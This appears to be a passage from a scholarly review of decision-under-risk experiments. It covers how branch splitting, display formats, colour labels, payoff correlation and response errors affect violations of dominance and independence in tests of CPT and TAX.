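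The rise in the middle is a change in choices between matched gambles, so it is evidence against restricted branch independence, although Birnbaum and Schmidt did not report a significance test for this pair. The rise resembles the reversed effect in Leland and colleagues' transparent frames. CPT and TAX both predict a shift towards the safe gamble at this step, and the other two models predict no shift. An experimenter who used only the coalesced choices would have seen a difference of two or three points and no sign that either axiom had failed.

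## Choosing how to display probabilities

Splitting a branch may change choices only because of how the probabilities are displayed. When they appear as decimals, a reader has to add .05 and .05 and compare the total with .10 to see that gamble I dominates gamble J. People might combine branches correctly if the probabilities were easier to understand. In his 2004 experiments, the source of the opening example, Birnbaum looked for a format in which choices would satisfy both coalescing and CPT.

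### Seven ways to show one choice

The table shows how gambles I and J looked in each format, in coalesced form.

| Format | Gamble I | Gamble J |
|---|---|---|
| Text, rising order | .05 to win $12, .05 to win $14, .90 to win $96 | .10 to win $12, .05 to win $90, .85 to win $96 |
| Text, falling order | The same lines, starting with $96 | The same lines, starting with $96 |
| Pie chart | Slices of 90%, 5% and 5% | Slices of 85%, 5% and 10% |
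| Ticket counts | 90 tickets of $96, 5 of $14, 5 of $12 | 85 tickets of $96, 5 of $90, 10 of $12 |
| List of 20 prizes | A line of eighteen $96s, a line with one $14, a line with one $12 | A line of seventeen $96s, a line with one $90, a line with two $12s |
| List, at most ten a line | As above, with the $96s on lines of ten and eight | As above, with the $96s on lines of ten and seven |
| "At least x" | .90 to win $96 or more, .95 to win $14 or more, certain to win $12 or more | .85 to win $96 or more, .90 to win $90 or more, certain to win $12 or more |

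Several of these formats came from colleagues who expected them to reduce the violations. Christof Tatka suggested that a branch's weight might depend on its position on the page rather than the rank of its prize. If so, reversing the order of the lines should reverse the results. Sandra Schneider thought that graphs would help. A pie chart shows that the two 5% slices of gamble I together cover the same area as the 10% slice of gamble J. The ticket counts are based on Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage's argument that people reason better with frequencies than with probabilities.

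The lists go further and remove the numerical probabilities. A participant can cross out seventeen $96s and one $12 on each side, which leaves $96 and $14 in gamble I against $90 and $12 in gamble J. With the "at least x" format, participants don't have to add probabilities, because it shows the ones that define dominance. It also resembles the way theorists write CPT. Peter Wakker, who still considered CPT the best model, agreed that the format would be an interesting one for testing it.

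Each of the 3,440 participants made 20 choices in a web browser. Twelve of these were the same in every condition apart from the display, and they tested stochastic dominance, coalescing, restricted branch independence and both forms of cumulative independence twice each. The rest were warm-ups and fillers. In each study, three participants drawn at random played one of their chosen gambles for up to $110.

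Only some of the comparisons between formats are true experiments. Birnbaum randomly assigned people to text or pie charts in the first study, and to ticket counts or plain lists in the second. The third study, on marble colors, is covered in the next section. The fourth compared the "at least x" format with text in descending order. But two other groups, who saw lists in smaller type or lists with a line break after every ten prizes, took part in separate follow-ups.

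### Dominance in each format

The first percentage in each cell below is for gambles I and J, and the second is for a similar pair, ($99, .94; $8, .03; $6, .03) and ($99, .91; $96, .03; $6, .06).

| Format | Participants | Chose the dominated gamble, coalesced | Chose the dominated gamble, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, rising order | 172 | 63%, 56% | 13%, 7% |
| Text, falling order | 169 | 59%, 67% | 8%, 14% |
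| Pie charts, compared with rising text | 353 | 66%, 65% | 12%, 8% |
| Pie charts, compared with falling text | 305 | 65%, 64% | 13%, 6% |
| Ticket counts | 342 | 71%, 67% | 6%, 13% |
| List | 377 | 61%, 60% | 9%, 16% |
| List, smaller type | 267 | 64%, 62% | 13%, 14% |
| List, at most ten a line | 693 | 56%, 50% | 13%, 15% |
| "At least x" | 445 | 80%, 86% | 18%, 14% |
| Text, falling order (control for "at least x") | 160 | 59%, 65% | 12%, 16% |

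Across all the new conditions, including those with marbles, people violated dominance in 64.3% of coalesced choices and 12.2% of split ones. The same participants saw both forms, so Luce's objection to comparing different groups does not apply. For gambles I and J, 1,924 people chose the dominated gamble in coalesced form and the better one in split form, while 130 did the reverse.

Tatka's conjecture fails, because reversing the lines made almost no difference. Pie charts and ticket counts did not help either. Most surprisingly, neither did the plain list, even though a participant could find the better gamble just by crossing out equal tickets.

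Birnbaum concludes that people treat each line of tickets, not each ticket, as a branch. If each ticket were a branch, gambles I and J would each have 20 branches of probability .05. The branches would match by rank, and TAX would predict that people choose I, but 61% chose J. To make the split version, Birnbaum moved one $96 ticket in gamble I and one $12 ticket in gamble J onto lines of their own. Each gamble still had the same 20 tickets, but only 9% chose J.

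The lists broken at ten prizes a line provide a second test of this idea. If each line is a branch, the break gives both gambles an additional $96 branch, which brings their values closer together under TAX. Birnbaum puts the values at $63.9 for I and $68.4 for J, a difference of $4.5, compared with $17.3 for the unbroken versions. But with its prior parameters, the model gives $53.9 for I, so the published $63.9 looks like a misprint that carried over into the subtraction. The correct difference is about $14. Violations fell to an average of 53%, the lowest rate in any of the new conditions but still significantly above half. TAX correctly predicts the direction of the change, but a gap that shrinks by a sixth gives much less reason to expect fewer violations than one that shrinks by three-quarters. Some of the drop may also reflect who took part, since a separate sample saw the broken lists.

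The "at least x" format increased violations, the opposite of its intended effect. They occurred in 83% of choices, against 62% in the randomly assigned control group, and both figures are higher after correction for errors (see the section on response errors). One possible reason is that people misread the cumulative figures as separate branches. Gamble J would then seem to offer a .90 chance of $90 where gamble I offered a .95 chance of $14. With the probabilities misread this way, TAX gives J a value about $25 higher than I's, a larger difference than in the ordinary format. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result shows that people do not choose the dominated gamble merely because they can't add two small probabilities.

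### Cumulative and branch independence

Each of the 12 new conditions, counting the two with marbles, included four tests of cumulative independence. In 47 of these 48 tests, more people switched in the direction that violates cumulative independence than in the direction it permits. All 24 tests of upper cumulative independence were significant.

The exception was a test of the lower condition in the plain list format, using the worked example from the section on building choice pairs. Forty-five people made the forbidden switch (SR″) and 99 made the permitted one (RS″). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it did not recur in very similar displays. The same lists in smaller type produced 53 forbidden and 48 permitted switches, and the broken lists produced 127 and 80.

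The other test of the lower condition suggests that lists do make some difference. It used these choices:

S = ($52, .05; $48, .05; $3, .90) or R = ($96, .05; $12, .05; $3, .90)

S″ = ($52, .10; $12, .90) or R″ = ($96, .05; $12, .95)

Under lower cumulative independence, the safe gamble should be at least as popular in the second choice as in the first. In the three list conditions, its share fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, and none of these drops was significant. In the other nine conditions, it fell by 11 to 36 points, and every drop was significant. Birnbaum describes the effects of format as minimal, which is accurate for dominance and upper cumulative independence but understates this difference. A researcher who tested only lower cumulative independence with the plain list would have reported that CPT passed. However, CPT failed at least one of the properties in every format.

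The tests of restricted branch independence gave weaker evidence. With the gambles S, R, S′ and R′ from the worked example, 984 people switched in the SR′ direction and 649 in the RS′ direction. With a second set of gambles, the counts were 916 and 782. These totals include 1,348 people from an earlier experiment. Both imbalances are statistically significant and contradict CPT's published weighting function, but the second is small.

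Birnbaum warns that these tests were "not optimal" because the studies had no graded series of prizes. The prizes suited few participants, who were less risk-averse than the prior TAX parameters imply. About half the participants chose the risky gamble in both choices of the worked example, and higher safe prizes might have revealed violations in this group.

### Graphs designed to make cancelling easy

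The 2008 experiments by Birnbaum, Kathleen Johnson and Jay-Lee Longbottom arose from a disagreement. Johnson and Longbottom were confident that better graphs would overturn the earlier results, and they designed two new formats to do so.

The first was a histogram in which the height of each prize's bar showed its probability, with the percentage printed as well. The researchers reasoned that bar charts are more familiar than pie charts, and that people would notice that part of the $12 bar in gamble J had become a $14 bar in gamble I. They randomly assigned 295 undergraduates to histograms and 125 to ordinary text. In coalesced form, the histogram group chose the dominated gamble 72% and 76% of the time in the two pairs, and the text group 70% and 61%. In split form, the rates were 16% and 11% for histograms and 21% and 13% for text. The paper's count of individual answers implies higher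 rates for gambles I and J in split form, 24% and 39%, but these are still well below half. Across all 20 choices, the two groups' percentages correlated at .97.

The second format combined a graph with a list by showing 20 tickets in vertical columns, one per branch. A taller column meant a more likely prize, and participants could match tickets by looking up and down. The 408 undergraduates who saw this format violated dominance even more often, in 81% and 86% of coalesced choices. The rates for split choices were 12% and 16%.

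These students also answered two sets of Allais choices, which test whether the format affects cancellation. In the first set, 16 of the 20 tickets were the same in both gambles and paid $2, $40 or $98, depending on the choice. In the second set, 17 tickets were the same and paid $7, $50 or $100. When the branches were matched, the shared tickets had their own column. If everyone cancelled them, the percentages in the last column of this table would be equal within each set.

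| Shared tickets | Chose the risky gamble, coalesced | Chose the risky gamble, matched branches |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tickets of $2 | 62% | 45% |
| 16 tickets of $40 | – | 43% |
| 16 tickets of $98 | 11% | 55% |
| 17 tickets of $7 | 78% | 73% |
| 17 tickets of $50 | – | 50% |
| 17 tickets of $100 | 29% | 78% |

*The researchers showed the choices with a middle shared prize in one form only.*

The coalesced choices show a large Allais effect in both sets, and matching removes it. But the matched percentages are not equal. When the shared prize rose from $40 to $98, 103 students switched to the risky gamble and 50 switched to the safe one. When it rose from $50 to $100, the numbers were 135 and 22. Many students did not cancel the shared tickets, even though the format encouraged them to. This is better evidence against branch independence than the same result in plain text.

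The violations favor different theories. Raising the shared prize from the middle to the top moved people towards risk, as TAX predicts and CPT does not. Raising it from $7 to $50 moved people the other way, with 133 switching to the safe gamble and 41 to the risky one. CPT predicts this switch. TAX with its prior parameters predicts the safe gamble both times, but 73% chose the risky gamble when the shared prize was $7. In Birnbaum's earlier experiment with colored marbles, only 48% chose the risky gamble in that choice. The difference could come from the format or from the participants, since people were not randomly assigned to the two experiments.

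A more recent display also failed to make dominance obvious. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) placed one gamble's tickets directly above the other's and made each branch's width proportional to its number of tickets. They expected this to make dominance easy to see. Before training, 68% of participants chose J over I in coalesced form, and 18% did so when the branches matched.

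### Practical choices for an experimenter

Any of these formats will do for testing whether people satisfy coalescing, so researchers can choose the most convenient one. Lists are the least flexible. A list of 20 tickets can only show probabilities in steps of .05, so Birnbaum had to round each .03 in the second dominance pair up to a whole ticket. Long lists also made some people scroll, so one group saw smaller type.

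The layout of lines needs more care than the choice between pies and tickets. If a new line acts as a new branch, a browser that wraps a long row of prizes may split a branch on some participants' screens but not on others, without the experimenter knowing. Using fixed line breaks or showing a single number per branch avoids this problem.

The position of the pieces of a split branch can also matter. In *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, Guhling and Römeis (2026) showed 400 people tables in which each column represented an event and its width represented the event's probability. A single split of the column that favored the safer option raised that option's share of choices by about 19.5 percentage points. Moving one of the pieces to the far right of the table reduced this effect by about 9 points. Reversing the order of the lines made little difference in Birnbaum's text format, so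 position may matter more in tables, or only when the pieces are separated. An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by keeping the pieces side by side.

A new format also needs its own control group, because violation rates vary with the participants. Birnbaum tried to recruit highly educated people for an earlier web experiment that presented the same choices in plain text. In the two pairs, 58% and 46% of those participants chose the dominated gamble, compared with 73% and 64% of undergraduates in the laboratory. That gap is wider than most of the differences between formats, so a new graph tested on a more educated sample could easily seem to reduce violations even if it had no effect.

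The advice changes if the purpose is to help people choose well, for example between medical treatments. Birnbaum and colleagues recommend matched branches in whatever format is convenient, provided one agrees that people should satisfy dominance. The "at least x" format had the worst record, even though it states the probabilities that define dominance.

### Monkeys and gambles without words

Every format so far relies on written instructions, but experiments with monkeys do not, so they might show whether violations of independence can arise without verbal description. Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022), in *Risky choice*, tested three rhesus monkeys, which used a joystick to choose between two gambles on a screen and then received the juice or water they had won. Each possible amount appeared as a horizontal bar. The bar's vertical position showed the amount (0, 0.25 or 0.5 ml),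 with larger amounts higher up, and its length showed the probability, with longer bars for more likely amounts.

Each monkey faced 18 tests of the Allais type and 18 of the common ratio type, each repeated many times over several months. In an Allais test, the first choice was between a sure 0.25 ml and a gamble on all three amounts. For the second choice, the experimenters replaced the shared chance of 0.25 ml with the same chance of nothing. Outright reversals, with a significant preference in each direction, occurred in only 9 of the 108 tests, and eight of these came from one animal. Smaller but significant changes in how often a monkey chose each option occurred in 46% of tests.

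The 46% overstates the violations because it includes the common ratio tests. In those tests, expected utility combined with random error also predicts some change, since the two options are closer in value in the second choice. The Allais tests do not have this problem, and 22 of 54 showed a significant change. In 17 of those 22, the change was the reverse of the usual Allais pattern, with the monkeys more willing to gamble when the shared amount was 0.25 ml than when it was nothing.

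Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues found that CPT fitted the choices better than expected value or expected utility, and they attribute the violations to probability weighting. But their Allais tests, like the original paradox, cannot distinguish probability weighting from a failure of coalescing, because the shared chance of nothing merges with the gamble's existing chance of nothing into a single longer bar. A split form would have been hard to add because a bar's vertical position shows the amount, so two branches with the same amount would fall on the same line. The model comparison also left out TAX and every other model that violates coalescing.

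The monkeys' gambles can also be affected by framing, even though they use no words. The animals needed more than 10,000 practice trials to learn what the bars meant. The survey *The description–experience gap* observes that monkeys learn any such symbols from the outcomes that follow them, so their choices always mix description with experience. Violations in these experiments show that independence can fail without written instructions, but not how the same animals would choose with another display.

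Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, gave similar independence tests to two monkeys and 126 people. A statistical model fitted to the people's choices predicted the monkeys' choices well, with correlations of about .8, but a model fitted to the people's violations of independence had a correlation of only .08 with the monkeys' violations. The people's pooled choices showed no significant violation. Seak and colleagues attribute the difference between the species to the shape of their utility functions. However, the monkeys saw bars, played for water and repeated each choice many times, while the people saw pie charts with numbers, played for up to $20 and made each choice once. Any of these differences might have changed the pattern of violations, and the experimenters could have kept the display the same.

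## Labelling events and lining up outcomes

A display can also affect how participants think two gambles are related. If both urns contain red marbles, a participant may treat "drawing red" as a single event that determines both prizes. But the experimenter will draw from only one urn, and the two may hold different numbers of red marbles. Defenders of prospect theory have used this kind of mistake to explain violations of dominance.

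### The marble problem

The explanation comes from a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, gave to two groups. The first group, of 88 people, chose between boxes A and B:

| | White | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles in each box | 90% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| A | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| B | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

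Box B pays at least as much as A for every color, and all 88 chose it. For the second group, of 124 people, Tversky and Kahneman combined the colors that had the same consequence:

| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

C is the same gamble as A, and D is the same as B. One participant in ten was going to play the chosen gamble for money, but 58% still chose C, the dominated gamble.

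According to Tversky and Kahneman, the second version masks dominance because C pays more than D in "an identified state of the world", when a green marble is drawn. Someone who treats each color as one event can cancel white, red and yellow, which leaves a $30 win in C against a $10 loss in D. Cancelling red and yellow is a mistake because the boxes contain different numbers of those marbles. Tversky and Kahneman also changed the color of the marble that loses $10, from blue in B to green in D. If it had stayed blue, no color would have appeared in both boxes with different outcomes.

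The two versions therefore differ in both event framing and form. The first splits the branches so that every color has the same probability in both boxes, while the second coalesces them, so the probabilities no longer match. Coalescing also changes the number of attractive branches, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged, leaving C with two wins and one loss and D with one win and two losses.

They also offered an explanation that does not depend on the colors. In original prospect theory, separate chances of .06 and .01 together carry more weight than a single chance of .07. Applying Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting and value functions, but weighting each probability separately, gives C a value of 3.25 and D a value of 2.25. The equation therefore predicts that people will choose C even if no color appears in both boxes. CPT always gives D the higher value, so it can explain the result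 only if something like the labels misleads people before they evaluate the gambles.

Birnbaum points out that 58% of 124 is not significantly more than half (z = 1.78), so the second version may have confused people into guessing.

### Varying color and splitting separately

Birnbaum's third study in 2004 separated the two variables. He randomly assigned 157 undergraduates to groups of 74 and 83 and described every gamble as an urn of colored marbles. In a framed choice, corresponding branches of the two gambles had the same color. In gambles I and J, for example, red paid $96 and white paid $12 in both urns, while blue paid $14 in I and $90 in J. In an unframed choice, the two urns had no colors in common. Choices framed for one group were unframed for the other, and everyone saw the coalesced dominance choices both ways.

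If people cancel matching colors, the labels should have opposite effects in the two forms. In coalesced form, cancelling red and white leaves $14 against $90, so matching colors should increase violations. In split form, each color has the same probability in both urns, so matching colors should make dominance easier to see. The table shows the percentage of choices that violated dominance.

| | Coalesced | Split |
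|---|---|---|
| Matching colors | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| Different colors | 74.1% | 16.6% |

Both differences between the rows are in the expected direction, but they are only 0.5 and 2 points. Splitting reduced violations by about 60 points with matching colors and 57.5 points with different ones. In a sample of this size, a label effect of about five points could have gone unnoticed, but not one large enough to explain most violations.

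The result was similar for the eight choices that tested branch and cumulative independence, where matching colors might have encouraged people to cancel the shared branch. The percentages choosing each gamble differed between the groups by at most 11 points, which chance could explain in groups this small.

Labels are not necessary for violations of dominance, since 74% of choices violated it when the urns had no colors in common. But labels may add to violations in some problems. The colors in Birnbaum's urns I and J may have been less tempting to cancel than those in Tversky and Kahneman's boxes. The boxes differed by one red and one yellow marble in a hundred, while the urns differed by five red marbles, and J had twice as many white ones as I. A closer match might have produced a larger effect.

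### Labels and real correlation

The urns in Birnbaum's study were separate, so the gambles were statistically independent whatever colors the marbles had. Matching colors could at most make them seem related. An experimenter can create a real relation by using one draw to determine what both gambles would pay. Suppose that a single ticket numbered from 1 to 100 settles both I and J. The prizes can be assigned to the tickets in different ways without changing either gamble. One way is the matched arrangement used earlier to show that I dominates J. Another is this:

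| Tickets | 1–80 | 81–90 | 91–95 | 96–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $96 | $96 | $14 | $12 |
| J | $96 | $12 | $90 | $96 |

I still has 90 tickets worth $96, five worth $14 and five worth $12, and it still stochastically dominates J. But J now pays more on ten tickets, so someone who chooses I may regret it. The chances of this depend on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | I pays more | J pays more |
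|---|---|---|
| One draw, matched | 10% | 0% |
| Separate draws | 14% | 9% |
| One draw, opposed as above | 10% | 10% |

Expected utility, both versions of prospect theory and TAX value each gamble independently of the other, so they predict the same choice in all three arrangements if the branches stay the same. Theories in which people compare the gambles event by event can predict different choices.

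Diederich and Busemeyer (1999), in *Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making*, tested whether real correlation affects violations of dominance. They found frequent violations when the payoffs of the two options were negatively correlated, so that one tended to pay well when the other paid badly, and none when the payoffs were positively correlated. The violations were frequent only in relative terms. Jessup, Assaad and Wick (2018) report in *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?* that when different people saw the different correlations, even the most popular dominated option was chosen only 10% of the time.

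Diederich and Busemeyer explain the effect with decision field theory, a model of how preferences develop while a person deliberates. In this model, described in *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002), the person's attention moves among the possible events. At each moment, the person compares what the options would pay in the event they are considering and adds the difference to a running preference. They choose an option once their preference for it reaches a threshold.

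In the matched arrangement of I and J, every comparison is a tie or favors I. In the opposed arrangement, a person who thinks first about tickets 91 to 100 builds up a preference for J and may stop there. But if people attend to each group of tickets in proportion to its size, the comparisons favor I by an average of 40 cents, so the process leads fewer than half of people to choose J. Conflict between outcomes can explain some violations of dominance, but the 60% to 80% rates in Birnbaum's experiments need another cause.

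### Tables that line up outcomes and split them

Regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, also compares gambles event by event. It gives disproportionate weight to large differences between what a person gets and what they could have got. Experimenters tested this by changing which prizes fell in the same column of a table, but moving a prize often also changes how many columns it occupies.

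Take a riskier gamble with a .2 chance of $100 and a safer one with a .3 chance of $50. If the two prizes overlap, the table is

| Probability | .2 | .1 | .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Safer | $50 | $50 | $0 |

If they never occur together, it is

| Probability | .2 | .3 | .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Safer | $0 | $50 | $0 |

Regret theory predicts that the riskier gamble will be more popular in the second table, where giving up the $100 would mean getting nothing. But the safer gamble's $50 also occupies two columns in the first table and only one in the second. If each column is a branch, then under TAX with its prior parameters, the safer gamble is worth $15.07 and the riskier one $12.44 in the first table, while in the second the safer gamble is worth $7.85 and the riskier one $11.83. TAX thus predicts a switch to the riskier gamble without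 assuming regret, so comparing these two tables cannot separate the two explanations.

David Harless's 1992 experiment, described earlier, has this problem. Birnbaum notes that Harless's matrices split the larger prize of one gamble only when the outcomes were lined up. Splitting can therefore explain why the supposed regret effect appeared in the matrices but not in the text display, which never split a branch.

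People may sometimes anticipate regret, but because of the confound, an effect of alignment is evidence of it only if the experimenter kept the splitting constant. When Starmer and Sugden varied alignment and splitting separately, as described above, splitting accounted for most of the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman controlled for regret in a different problem. They told people that a game had a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Those who reached the second stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but had to choose between them before the game began. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the same final probabilities in one stage, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% of 81 people chose the $30. The two-stage game offers more scope for regret, since a player who reaches the second stage and loses knows they could have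 had $30 for certain. But the effect was equally strong in a modified version that equalized the opportunities for regret. Splitting remains a possible cause, as in Schmidt and Seidl's similar two-stage game.

### Allais choices with one die or two

Bruhin and colleagues tested the effect of real correlation on the Allais paradox with 283 participants in Lausanne. One of their choices, with payoffs in points worth a hundredth of a Swiss franc, was between

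X = (2,500, .33; z, .66; 0, .01) and Y = (2,400, .34; z, .66).

In the usual Allais pattern, people choose Y when the shared payoff z is 2,400 and X when it is 0. Each participant faced the gambles under two rules. With independent payoffs, X and Y depended on separate rolls of a die. With dependent payoffs, a single roll determined both, so the shared payoff occurred in both gambles on the same rolls.

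CPT predicts the same choices under both rules. The experiment compared it with salience theory, in which people give extra weight to events where the payoffs differ most. When z is 0 and the payoffs are independent, the most salient event is X paying 2,500 and Y paying nothing, which favors X. This event cannot occur when a single roll determines both payoffs. The most salient event is then X paying nothing and Y paying 2,400, whatever the value of z, so salience theory predicts no Allais pattern.

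The Allais pattern occurred in 28.3% of possible cases with independent payoffs and 16.9% with dependent ones. The opposite pattern occurred in roughly 7% of cases with either kind of payoff. Bruhin and colleagues treat the opposite pattern as noise and subtract its rate from that of the Allais pattern, which leaves a net effect 2.1 times as large with independent payoffs as with dependent ones. They conclude that both probability weighting and "choice set dependence" (valuing a gamble partly by what the alternative pays) affect choices.

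They then fitted a statistical model that assigns each person to the theory that best describes their choices.

| Type | Share of participants | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CPT | 38% | Probability sensitivity of .469 (1 means no distortion) |
| Salience theory | 34% | Salience parameter of .924 (1 means no distortion) |
| Expected utility | 28% | Nearly linear utility |

The estimate for the CPT group implies strong distortion, since X's .01 chance of nothing gets a weight of about .11 when z is 2,400. The distortion in the salience group is mild, with each step down the salience ranking lowering an event's relative weight by only 7.6%. This is still enough to produce the Allais pattern because the group's utility function is sharply curved.

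Bruhin and colleagues checked the classification on a separate task, in which people often choose the safer of two gambles but then put a higher value on the riskier one. These preference reversals, minus those in the opposite direction, made up 43% of cases in the salience group, 33% in the expected utility group and 26% in the CPT group. The ordering supports the classification, although the model underestimated reversals by about 27 percentage points in every group.

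The main comparison, however, also has a confound. Half the participants saw independent gambles side by side in coalesced form, and the other half saw them in a table of joint outcomes. Everyone saw dependent gambles in a table. When z is 0, the single-roll table has columns of .33, .66 and .01, which is the canonical split form. Y's 2,400 then occupies two columns and X's 2,500 only one. The TAX values below are in francs and treat each column as a branch.

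| Display when z is 0 | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, side by side | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Independent, in a table | 5.68 | 5.56 |
| Dependent, in a table | 4.61 | 7.21 |

When z is 2,400, TAX assigns a value of 17.61 to X and 24 to the sure Y. It therefore narrowly predicts the Allais pattern when payoffs are independent, and predicts no Allais pattern when they are dependent. Salience theory makes the same predictions, but TAX makes them without using correlation.

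Bruhin and colleagues considered splitting as an explanation and rejected it. They argue that its effects should be stronger in tables, which make the separate columns prominent, whereas their main result holds in both presentations. But TAX also predicts the result in both. The net effect was 2.8 times as large with independent payoffs for people who saw the gambles side by side, and 1.6 times as large for those who saw tables throughout. The gap was thus wider where the change of rule also split coalesced gambles. Some of the people classified as salience types may have been responding to splitting, and the model had no category for such people.

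The dependent choices give clearer evidence about branch independence because their branches match. A net effect of about 10% remained under this rule, and it appeared in all three kinds of Allais problem, two of which change only the shared payoff. The effect was in the direction CPT predicts, as was the shift towards safety in the ticket-column experiment when the shared prize rose from $7 to $50. As in the earlier tests, this interpretation assumes equal error rates in the two choices.

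### What to hold fixed in a common-event table

To test whether alignment matters, an experimenter should keep each gamble's list of branches the same and change only which branches share a column. The riskier and safer gambles from the regret example need four columns for this:

| Probability | .2 | .1 | .2 | .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Safer, prizes overlap | $50 | $50 | $0 | $0 |
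| Safer, prizes apart | $0 | $50 | $50 | $0 |

The safer gamble has $50 branches of .2 and .1 and $0 branches of .2 and .5 in both versions. TAX assigns it the same value in both, so a change in preference would be evidence that alignment affects choices. The $50 branches stay next to each other because separating the pieces of a split branch can change choices. Varying the column order across participants would control for any remaining effect of position.

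A test of restricted branch independence needs the opposite precaution. Only the prize in the shared column should change, and the alignment and columns should stay the same even if a neighboring column then has the same prize.

The random draw should match the table, because a column describes a common event only if one draw determines the outcomes of both gambles. Participants need to know this. Bruhin and colleagues explained the difference between shared and separate draws in printed instructions and checked everyone's answers to comprehension questions before they began. If the gambles depend on separate draws, experimenters can avoid suggesting a connection by using different colors or separate bags, like the red and blue bags that Leland and colleagues used. Experimenters who want to study the effect of suggesting one can use the same colors for both gambles, but should then vary labels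 and splitting independently, as Birnbaum did.

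## Separating stable violations from response errors

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice. Most of the tests described so far treat an excess of one kind of switch as evidence against an axiom, but random errors can produce the same excess if people make them more often in one choice than in the other.

### Two explanations of one table

Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider (2010), in *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects*, illustrate the problem with a common ratio effect. In the first choice, R pays $46 with probability .01 and S pays $23 with probability .02. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by 50, so R′ is an even chance of $46 and S′ is a sure $23. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers R must also prefer R′. Suppose that 100 people answer as follows:

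| | Chose R′ | Chose S′ |
|---|---|---|
| Chose R | 51 | 23 |
| Chose S | 11 | 15 |

Of the 34 people who switched, 23 went from R to S′. The usual test of whether the two kinds of switch are equally common gives z = 2.06 and rejects expected utility. But two very different accounts reproduce the table.

| | Expected utility holds | Expected utility fails |
|---|---|---|
| Truly prefer R and R′ | 80% | 67% |
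| Truly prefer R and S′ | 0% | 17% |
| Truly prefer S and R′ | 0% | 0% |
| Truly prefer S and S′ | 20% | 16% |
| Error rate, first choice | .10 | .15 |
| Error rate, second choice | .30 | .15 |

In the first account, nobody's preferences violate the theory. The 80 people who prefer the risky gambles choose R 90% of the time in the first choice and choose S′ by mistake 30% of the time in the second, so they contribute 80 × .9 × .3 = 21.6 of the RS′ answers. The 20 people who prefer the safe gambles choose R by mistake 10% of the time and S′ 70% of the time, so they contribute 20 × .1 × .7 = 1.4, for a total of 23. In the second account, the error rates are equal and 17 people actually prefer R and S′.

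There is good reason to expect unequal error rates. In expected utility theory, the difference in value between R′ and S′ is 50 times the difference between R and S, so random noise of a fixed size would cause many more mistakes in the choice between R and S. The first account requires more mistakes in the choice between R′ and S′, so it would have to explain them some other way, but the table does not rule it out.

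### One choice, made twice

The true and error model estimates error rates from repeated choices. Let p be the proportion of people who truly prefer R to S, and let e be the probability that a person's answer is the opposite of their true preference. If a person's preference stays the same and their slips are independent, the possible pairs of answers have these probabilities:

P(R both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

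P(S both times) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

P(R then S) = P(S then R) = p(1 − e)e + (1 − p)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

In the last line, p cancels out, so we can calculate the error rate from the total rate of reversals, 2e(1 − e), whatever people prefer. If 32% of people reverse their answer, e is .2. The four frequencies have three degrees of freedom because they must add up to the number of people. Estimating p and e uses two of these, leaving one to test the model's prediction that the two orders of reversal are equally common.

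Errors pull observed percentages towards 50%, so they make a common violation look less common than it is. In the "at least x" display described earlier, 71% of participants violated dominance in both pairs, and Birnbaum estimated that 92% would have done so without errors. An error rate of about .12 would explain the gap, since .92 × .88² + .08 × .12² = .71. This calculation treats the two similar pairs as repetitions of one choice.

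The same algebra can be used to check experiments that did not repeat their choices. The observed proportion choosing R is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which differs from one half by (p − ½)(1 − 2e). As long as e is below one half, errors can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it. If the majority chooses R in one choice and S′ in the other by more than sampling error, expected utility cannot explain the result, even with unequal error rates. In the table above, 74% chose R and 62% chose R′, so the majority did not reverse and the imbalance does not prove a violation. The majority did reverse in the two coalesced Allais choices of Birnbaum and Schmidt's first study, where 59% and 25% took the risk.

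### Two choices, each made twice

A test of an axiom compares two choices, so the model needs an error rate for each, e and e′, and a proportion for each of the four true patterns. The probability of observing R and then S′ is

P(RS′) = p(RR′)(1 − e)e′ + p(RS′)(1 − e)(1 − e′) + p(SR′)ee′ + p(SS′)e(1 − e′)

Each term multiplies the share of people with one true pattern by the chance that their errors turn it into RS′. The other three observed patterns have similar equations. The four shares add to 1, so only three are free, and the two error rates bring the total to five parameters.

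| Times each person makes each choice | Possible response patterns | Degrees of freedom in the data | Left after estimating five parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 4 | 3 | None |
| Twice | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Four times | 256 | 255 | 250 |

Both accounts fit because single choices cannot determine the parameters, but repeating the choices can separate them. If expected utility holds with error rates of .10 and .30, 18% of people should reverse their answer to the first choice when asked again, and 42% should reverse their answer to the second. If the error rates are both .15, about 25% should reverse their answer to each. Over four repetitions, fewer than one person in 200 should choose both R and S′ every time under the first account, compared with nearly one in 20 under the second.

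To test the axiom, researchers fit the model twice, once with all four true patterns allowed and once with p(RS′) and p(SR′) set to zero. They measure the misfit by

G = 2 Σ f ln(f/q)

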